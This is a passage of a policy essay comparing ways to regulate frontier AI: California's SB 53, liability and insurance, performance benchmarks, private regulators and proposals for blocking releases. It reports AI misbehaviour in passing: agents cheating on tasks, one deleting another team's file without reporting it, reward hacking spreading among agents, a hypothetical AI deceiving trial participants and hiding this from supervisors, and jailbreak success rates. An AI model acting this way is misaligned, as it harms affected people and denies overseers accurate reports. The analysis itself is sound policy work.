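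People outside the company can use the record too. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests and internal experts indicated it could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

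The published framework let the watchdog make a specific legal allegation within days, instead of only complaining that the release seemed careless. But the case also shows that a framework can be a weak legal ground for delaying a release when the company interprets its own rules. OpenAI set out its interpretation in the model's safety report, which it published when the release was already under way. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

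A record helps whistleblowers for a related reason. Bommasani and colleagues found that many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who reported a breach of company policy might have had no protection. If the policy is legally binding, the employee can safely report a breach. But the record must be accurate, and companies have less reason to write candidly if prosecutors may read it later.

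The law also has to cover the incident in question. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of state attorneys general then demanded information from the company under consumer protection and privacy laws. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, has since asked California to extend it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that extending the law might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

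The remaining benefit is that, over time, developers and the state can learn which tests work if developers record them in enough detail. Bommasani and colleagues call this evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce the information needed to write better rules. They had little information to start from. In a 2024 index of major developers' disclosures, the average score was 47% for risks and 31% for the measures taken against them.

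Learning requires records that researchers can compare, but companies that write their own frameworks tend to describe things differently. Coglianese and Lazer note that some regulators partly remedy this by keeping the binding rule general and publishing detailed voluntary guidance. Researchers also need to know what happened after release. Catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to show which tests predict them, so the evidence has to come from smaller failures. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting these, and cite aviation, where NASA collects confidential incident reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. Finally, someone has to be able to change the rules. Anthropic asked for regulators to have the power to update them, and for more detailed disclosure than SB 53 requires.

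### Disclosure first

Before California adopted SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars how the state should govern AI. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill and summarised its approach as "trust but verify": developers would publish what they know about their models' risks and how they test for them, and independent outsiders would check what they published.

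Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as their main example of why checking matters. Cigarette companies had their own research confirming that smoking was harmful, yet publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. Litigation brought the documents out and led to a settlement in 1998, decades after outside researchers had established the link with lung cancer. Good internal records didn't help the public while only the companies could read them. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that AI developers have the same motives, but they note that developers' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and they propose legal protection for people who do it in good faith.

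The California State Senate office behind SB 53 cited the report and presented the bill as turning voluntary commitments into a level playing field. Amodei explains in his 2026 essay why Anthropic supported laws of this kind and initially asked for nothing stronger. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but much less clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed legislation might therefore have imposed "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the most important risks. Disclosure would show which dangers were real so that legislators could target them.

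He bases this partly on Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He says that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. The 95% figure sounds like an illustration rather than a measurement, but the problem is plausible.

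SB 53 makes documents like the Responsible Scaling Policy binding. Amodei argues that a company can revise its own framework much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. That keeps the requirements relevant, but a company under pressure can also weaken them, which is a problem for process mandates. A law could let developers change their frameworks but require them to publish each change, with reasons, before the release it affects. This would at least make it harder to lower the standard just before a launch.

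Anthropic had little to lose from a disclosure law. It acknowledged that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. At those companies, the law would mainly prevent backsliding. Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough and wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

### What if the plan is lenient?

A developer that writes its own plan can follow it fully while promising very little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". This differs from symbolic compliance, because the company may do exactly what its lenient plan says. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that keep their own costs down unless a regulator can judge whether the plans are rigorous enough.

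Supporters reply that a lenient plan is embarrassing if everyone can read it. Massachusetts keeps companies' plans for reducing toxic chemicals confidential, so neighbours can't compare one factory's plan with another's. SB 53 makes frontier safety frameworks public. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if disclosures are public and outsiders verify them, a company that departs from good practice will attract scrutiny, and developers will have a reason to compete on safety in a "race to the top".

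Comparing companies' frameworks is possible but takes expertise. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks define risk tiers differently and vary in how often they require tests, how much margin they leave below a danger threshold, and what the company will do if a model crosses it. One developer might promise to delete a dangerous model and another only to pause work on it. A journalist can spot that difference, but it is much harder to tell whether one company's threshold for biological risk is stricter than another's when each uses its own tests.

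Someone with influence over developers also has to care what they publish. Large customers, insurers, employees and legislators might, but a buyer who mainly wants the most capable model may not read the framework. Publication also lets developers see where they have promised more than their competitors. It raises standards only if the embarrassment of having a weak plan outweighs the legal risk of having a strong one. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because OpenAI's framework mentioned extra safeguards, and a company that had never promised any would not have faced the same allegation.

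## The case for judging results: liability, performance standards and private verifiers

A developer can write a demanding safety framework, follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Critics of process mandates conclude that the law should judge how safe the model is, or make the developer pay if the model does harm. Much of their case comes from older fields of law in which companies learned to produce the required paperwork without changing much else.

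### How paperwork comes to stand in for safety

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it precisely. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Employers could point to these as signs that they took the law seriously, whether or not they changed whom they hired and promoted. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped define what the law required of them.

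This is symbolic compliance, and it can happen without bad faith. A personnel manager may believe in the grievance procedure, and a judge can check that it exists far more easily than whether it prevents discrimination. The legal scholar Ari Waldman described a similar pattern in data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), arguing that companies had turned privacy duties into checklists and paper trails that could satisfy a regulator but had little influence on the engineers who designed the products.

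The same could happen in frontier AI. A developer could appoint a safety committee that approves every launch within a day, and a regulator might accept the committee's minutes as sufficient evidence of compliance. Edelman and Waldman show how this could happen, but not how often it would among a dozen companies that journalists and rivals watch closely.

A process mandate can also lock developers into today's methods, even though flexibility is supposed to be its main advantage. Companies want to know what will count as compliance, so regulators tend to endorse a standard. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe how the EU's proposed AI Act would treat compliance with certain industry standards as compliance with the law. If one of those standards listed a test, a developer would have a reason to keep running it after models had learned to recognise it, and little reason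 to pay for a better one.

Mandating process can also create false assurance. The proposed Act required human oversight of high-risk systems, but Hadfield and Clark cite research in which even experts trusted AI recommendations too much. In some experiments, people were more likely to trust a faulty recommendation if someone had explained the model to them. A company could appoint a supervisor and document the role, and people could then trust the system more than they should.

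Finally, the paperwork takes up the time of scarce staff. Few people can design a good uplift trial, and they often have to explain it to a regulator too. This objection is weaker when the testers would have needed the record anyway, for instance to repeat the trial on the next model. It is stronger for low-value requirements like those Amodei complained about in Anthropic's own policy.

### What risk regulation leaves out

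Kaminski (2023) argues more broadly in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that lawmakers who treat the harms of AI as risks to manage also take on "policy baggage", the habits and problems of risk regulation in other fields. They usually assume that a company will use the technology, so they focus on how to fix it and seldom consider whether anyone should use it at all. Their laws deal better with harms that are easy to count than with harms that aren't, and can make a political choice look technical. How much risk of an epidemic the public should bear is a political question, yet the EU code lets each developer write its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

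Risk regulation also does little for people injured by a system. Someone wrongly rejected by hiring software wants to contest the decision or receive compensation, and an assessment of the software's average error rate does not let her do either. Kaminski notes that the EU's data protection law combines risk assessment with individual rights, but the lighter risk regulation that lawmakers now favour for AI typically offers no compensation. It also lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide, in which injured people bring cases that no regulator anticipated and courts adjust the law in response.

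Kaminski's main examples are self-driving cars, recruitment and health care, where a particular person suffers the harm and can sue. A right to contest a decision would be of little use in an epidemic. But her points about uncountable harms and hidden political choices apply to frontier models, perhaps more strongly. A legislature can avoid the loss of lawsuits by requiring a documented process while leaving the right to sue intact. But a court may accept the documents as a defence, as the judges Edelman studied did.

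### Making developers pay for harm

Under liability, the government doesn't need to know how to test AI well, because a developer that expects to pay for any harm has its own reason to find out.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally better than using one. For activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment, Shavell thinks the law should constrain conduct directly in important ways.

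The main weakness of liability for catastrophes is that a company may be unable to pay for them, which is called the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a party that spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident causing a loss L. Society is best off when the party minimises x + p(x)L. But under strict liability, a risk-neutral party with assets y smaller than L can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on care.

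Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and its model could help start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. Two more months of review would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The review is worth 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to society. But the developer can lose no more than its $100 billion in assets, so the review saves it only $0.5 billion. If waiting would cost the developer $0.8 billion, it launches early.

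A negligence rule does better here. If the court regards two more months as reasonable care, a developer that waits owes nothing even if the epidemic happens. Waiting therefore removes a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, which is worth $1 billion to the developer, so it waits. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule produces proper care at lower levels of assets than strict liability does. But if a rival's imminent launch raises the cost of waiting to $2 billion, the developer hurries under either rule, even though the review is still worth $5 billion to society.

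To find negligence, a court also has to know what a reasonable developer would have done. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out that the injured party would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Under current US law, withholding the model doesn't count as one. Without an agreed testing standard, a court would probably look at what other developers do and at the company's own records, which would bring back the problem of symbolic compliance.

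### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes to solve the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if none occurs. Developers would be strictly liable, and when a model caused a smaller harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

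In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in ordinary damages. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

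The example leaves out the chance that a near miss goes undetected. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, which a smaller developer might be unable to pay. The judgment-proof problem then returns, and it gets worse as near misses become rarer.

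Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warning shots are rare. He also accepts that a company might learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without reducing the catastrophic risk, so he would limit punitive damages to cases where the same precautions reduce both. A court would have to identify those precautions and estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of this kind, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. This is a real advantage over a regulator who has to set a limit in advance. It is less of an advantage over a process mandate, which requires the developer to investigate the risk but doesn't require the government to quantify it.

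The legal obstacles are large too. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and are reluctant to approve sums that are many times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks legislation is the most likely way to change this. Legislation could also set out the rules before the first disaster, which matters because developers change their behaviour when they expect to pay damages.

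His other proposal is to require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous a model's capabilities are. A developer could release the model only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. The insurance must be compulsory because a company with few assets has little reason to buy full cover. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets faces a possible liability of $100,000. If he bought full insurance, seven-tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 that he would never have had to pay himself.

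Insurance can make a customer less careful if the insurer can't see what the customer is doing. Shavell's example is a nuclear plant whose insurer can't tell how well the plant trains its operators. An AI insurer could check that a filter was switched on, but would find it harder to judge whether the red team had done thorough work. It would probably ask for records and audits, much as a process mandate does. Unlike a regulator, though, the insurer would lose money if it asked for the wrong ones. But no plausible policy would cover a trillion-dollar epidemic, and the insurer has no financial reason to worry about losses above the policy's limit.

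Liability can relieve competitive pressure because it applies to every developer that a court can reach. But a lawsuit that is unlikely to succeed, like a fine that regulators seldom impose, deters a developer only if the payment would be very large. A developer may also hope to have beaten its competitors by the time a court rules. Compulsory insurance works better here because every company has to satisfy an insurer before launch.

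Weil concedes that liability can't make a company pay for pushing its rivals to hurry. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds by releasing a model with less care. If OpenAI's model then causes harm, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil would address the race with other measures, such as international coordination and exemptions from antitrust law.

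### Can anyone measure danger before release?

A performance standard avoids the long wait for a court ruling, but it needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones. Such tests now exist for some kinds of behaviour. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

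The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google released Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in the same month, yet Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6%. A legal limit of 10% would have allowed Neon and blocked Hydrogen, which is a clearer answer than any comparison of Google's documents would give.

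The score depends on how well the testers detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its review of agents' test records. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but it covers only the planted opportunities.

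An agent's score when working alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have the result accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A model could therefore pass a legal test on its own and fail badly once a customer used it in a team.

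A rate also doesn't measure harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks. Most of these incidents might be trivial, but the rate wouldn't show whether any were serious.

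Showing that catastrophic failures are rare enough can take an unmanageable number of test runs. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model does something disastrous less than once in a million runs would therefore take about three million runs without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use.

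Tests of safeguards need careful reading for a similar reason. Gray Swan found that 2.9% of attempts to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have about an even chance of success. A standard that capped the success rate at 3% per attempt might sound strict but offer little protection unless the developer also banned people who keep trying.

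Companies could also train to the test. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. But if a company needed a certain score to launch, it would have a strong reason to build similar tasks and train on them. This might make the model more honest in general, or only in situations that look like Gray Swan's. A regulator could keep changing the tasks, but that would make it harder to compare models over time, and developers would object to failing a test they couldn't inspect.

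If the test is sound, a performance standard directly relieves competitive pressure, because a rival that skips repairs gains nothing if its model then fails and can't be released. But once a model has passed, its developer is under as much pressure as before to stop looking for dangers the test doesn't measure. A standard for cheating or jailbreak resistance is therefore plausible now, but it would have to be combined with some duty to search for dangers that nobody can yet measure.

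### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, which would give private regulators a commercial reason to invent better tests. The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one, but could choose which and could switch. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator might then analyse data from the cars to spot risky behaviour, and would lose its licence if the cars it oversaw had too many accidents.

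Hadfield and Clark argue that this would correct a democratic failing of process mandates. In their view, the proposed AI Act required companies to manage risks but barely addressed how much risk was acceptable. It left the details to standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mostly of employees of the companies that will use the standards. Hadfield and Clark had industry ties too. At the time of writing, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Clark worked at Anthropic.

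Private regulation would be difficult to try with frontier AI developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with only two or three companies couldn't support competing regulators. Even with a dozen developers, each regulator would have only a handful of clients and could hardly afford to lose one. They also expect a government to benefit from supervising five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but this would save it no work if there were only a dozen companies. A government can use accident rates to judge whether a regulator of cars is doing its job, but it has no such measure for catastrophic risk from AI, so it would have to judge the private regulators by their tests and procedures.

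Hadfield and Clark also cite two failures of private or delegated oversight. Credit rating agencies misjudged risks before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were shielded from liability and no government body formally supervised them. The US aviation regulator had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. Private regulators need a government that can check their work, so they reduce the need for public expertise less than they first appear to.

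Requiring developers to buy oversight from private regulators would bind every developer, but the competitive pressure could move to the regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency while the licence guarantees quality. If quality is hard to measure, a developer in a hurry will choose whichever regulator approves models fastest. The government could assign regulators to developers instead, but this would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better methods.

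Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This is nearly the opposite of Weil's approach, since it gives up the threat of liability to get developers to cooperate with a verifier.

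The value of that trade depends on how strict the verifier is. A lax one would leave the public with neither careful testing nor the right to sue over misuse. The scheme also relieves competitive pressure only if developers value the protection more than the time certification takes. A company close to winning the race, or one that doubts anyone will sue it, could stay out and launch first. Stronger liability for companies that stay out would make joining more attractive, so Ball's scheme may need part of Weil's proposal to work.

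*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, addresses the separate question of whom the law should cover. They would single out companies, for example any that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, instead of singling out models by the computing power used to train them. Training computing power is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A rule for the whole company can also cover its security and its use of unreleased models.

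This would close the gap left by rules that apply only at release. But it would push the law back towards judging conduct, because judging a company, unlike scoring a model, means looking at how it makes decisions, whom it allows to object and what it does when the objectors are right.

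## The case that documents are not enough without power to block a release

A process mandate leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. If the company's testers object and lose the argument, nobody outside can overrule the company, and the records mostly help to assign blame afterwards. Some supporters of regulation conclude that the law must set minimum standards and give a public authority the legal power to delay, stop or reverse a release.

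In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough because the dangers they were meant to reveal had become clear. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He wants frontier models treated like airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. An aircraft maker's test records matter because the agency reviews them before the plane carries passengers and can refuse to certify it.

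The power to block a release can also remove the incentive to rush. In the worked example with two developers, each gained 1.5 by rushing, so an inspector who catches one rushed launch in three needs a fine above 4.5, nearly half the value of the market, to deter it. Suppose the authority instead holds any rushed model it catches until the company finishes the review. By then a careful rival has taken most of the customers, so the company gets a latecomer's 2 and still pays 1 for the review. It earns 1 instead of the 4 it would have earned by being careful. Even without a fine, being careful is more profitable if the authority catches more than one rushed launch in three.

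This works only if the authority treats both companies alike. Suppose it can hold A's models but never B's, and B rushes. A then earns −1.5 if it is careful, −1.5 if it rushes and gets caught, and 0 if it rushes and gets away with it, so A rushes too.

### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, addressed mainly to the US federal government, alongside the June essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

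Much of the framework mandates process. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, certify each year that they had done so, and report on their overall risks every six months. They would have to start using independent evaluators within six months of the law's enactment. An evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and say in a published review whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. It would have to keep trade secrets out of the review, but the company generally couldn't suppress criticism. OpenAI's right to block conclusions in METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol would be hard to reconcile with that restriction.

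Anthropic sets out several ways to give an agency blocking power, without choosing one. In the main version, the agency could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

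The condition about time and access is the most relevant to a hurried review. Under a rule like this, an evaluator given only three working days, as the UK's AI Security Institute was with Claude Opus 4.6, could say that the time was too short, and the agency would have grounds to act.

The remedies are weaker than they appear. The agency could fine the developer or block its further releases until it fixed the violation, but it could restrict a model already on the market only in extreme cases. A company might accept a delay to its next model if rushing the current one won it a large market. The evaluator also publishes its review after the risk report, which comes out every six months, so a model could be released between reviews.

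To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court for any remedy, hold equally capable models to the same standards, and act only on the listed violations, never on its own view of the risk. The last limit would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also keep the agency from acting on a danger its own scientists had spotted if the developer and its evaluator had both missed it. It would therefore matter a great deal who chose the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

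### A floor that only rises

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, deals more directly with lenient safety plans. Developers would still write their own plans, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them. The regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle and could raise them but not lower them. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle.

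That would stop companies from weakening their promises before a launch. It could also keep useless requirements in force, which was Amodei's complaint about Anthropic's early policy. ARI would let technical requirements relax as safety research advances, provided the public's margin of safety did not shrink. Applying that condition would require measuring the margin, which the available tests do poorly. A company might also keep quiet about a promising safeguard if announcing it would commit the company to it for years.

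ARI separates compliance, whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy, whether that framework is good enough. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned compliance, while Tyler Johnston's complaint that California lets a company choose its own plan concerned adequacy. The government would do all the compliance checks at first and always keep a share, though private verifiers might eventually take over much of the work. The government would never delegate judgments of adequacy, because they shape what the next rules should require.

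The blueprint also protects verifiers from depending on the companies they check. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. These rules make a captured verifier less likely, but with only a handful of developers, the revenue cap might leave verifiers short of work.

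For dangers that the standards don't anticipate, senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model, or to recall one. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension.

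ARI expects such orders to be rare, partly because frameworks would have to specify in advance when a company must stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved it. This may prove a greater power than the orders, because the blueprint sets no 72-hour limit on such a halt and a regulator could hold a model for weeks by disputing a safeguard.

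The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date makes it easier to drop a failed design, but also gives companies a date to lobby towards.

### The five principles of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei published the essay on November 30, the same day Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run.

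The main difference between the outline and the June framework is that the outline covers more of what happens inside the company. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that blocking should follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

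The fourth principle would keep a significantly more capable model from improving its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh's summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the fifth would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei had already proposed embedded evaluators in September, comparing them to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company can ignore complaints from an evaluator without that backing. The November outline gives the government such a power on paper, but doesn't explain how much weight an embedded evaluator's objection would carry.

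| | Anthropic's June framework | ARI's August blueprint | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus $100 million a year on training | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Grounds for a block | A missing or flawed evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A disputed safeguard, or a threat of severe harm | Unacceptable risk to the public |
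| What the authority can stop | Mainly releases | Development, internal use and releases | Training, internal use and releases |
| Main limits on the authority | Listed violations and court review | Statutory criteria, court review and the nine-year expiry | A defined administrative process |

In all three, a company that complied could still be sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition to liability.

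### What an authority could know

An authority that can block a release still needs reliable information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions.

At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, auditors get more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

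A regulator acting on today's audits could therefore be deceived. Deception is a bigger problem when the regulator clears a model than when it blocks one, because a company has plenty of reason to hide a danger and almost none to invent one. Requiring level 4 before any release would halt all releases. A realistic law would therefore have to accept some risk of deception, though it could reduce that risk by protecting whistleblowers and punishing false statements, as Anthropic's framework would.

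Approval can also go out of date. Companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. A single approval at launch would not cover later changes, so an authority with power over releases would also have to decide which updates count as new releases.

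Staffing can matter as much as legal power. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory pre-release tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every launch. Making developers wait until CAISI finishes would protect the review, but an understaffed agency could then hold up the whole industry.

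### What happened when Washington stepped in

None of the three designs is law, but Washington still influenced several releases in 2026. Those cases give some idea of how blocking power works without written rules.

In May, the White House prepared an executive order that would have invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have decided which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. President Trump called off the signing on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that he said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar,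 had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fears that voluntary review would become licensing.

The postponed order delayed no releases. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) notes that leading developers already submitted models to CAISI voluntarily. If Trump had signed the order, it would have delayed only the companies that took part. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a participating lab would ship later than one that stayed out, putting it in the same position as the lone careful developer in the worked example. They still thought the security benefits were worth the delay.

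They also cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every developer used the full 90 days, the government would be examining about six models at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day period.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It cut the maximum access period to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted 14. The 30 days come before a model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government may choose together, so the public could wait longer. Participation remained voluntary, and the order stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing or preclearance. As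 with the May draft, companies that declined would face no delay, and the NSA would set the threshold with a classified test. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that officials might use the review period to extract concessions, and could widen or narrow its scope without telling the public.

The most forceful intervention came ten days later, on June 12, when the White House told Anthropic that, under an export control directive, no foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and the more powerful Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. The restriction covered people abroad and foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees on work visas. Brown reports in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that Anthropic had no immediate way to separate those users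 from everyone else, so it withdrew both models entirely, three days after Fable 5's release.

The directive applied only to Anthropic, so its rivals could keep selling their models. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, and said the examples it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The argument is plausible, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. A rule against any successful jailbreak would also have blocked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safeguards Gray Swan sometimes got past.

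Brown suspects retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, though a federal judge temporarily blocked that designation. Sacks denied any connection and said the aim was to keep a "cyber weapon" out of the wrong hands. Without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the decision was made for security or as punishment.

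Washington also influenced OpenAI, which staggered the release of GPT-5.6. A staggered release does less commercial damage than a withdrawal, because some customers get the model early. But the company still loses time if its rivals can launch to everyone at once.

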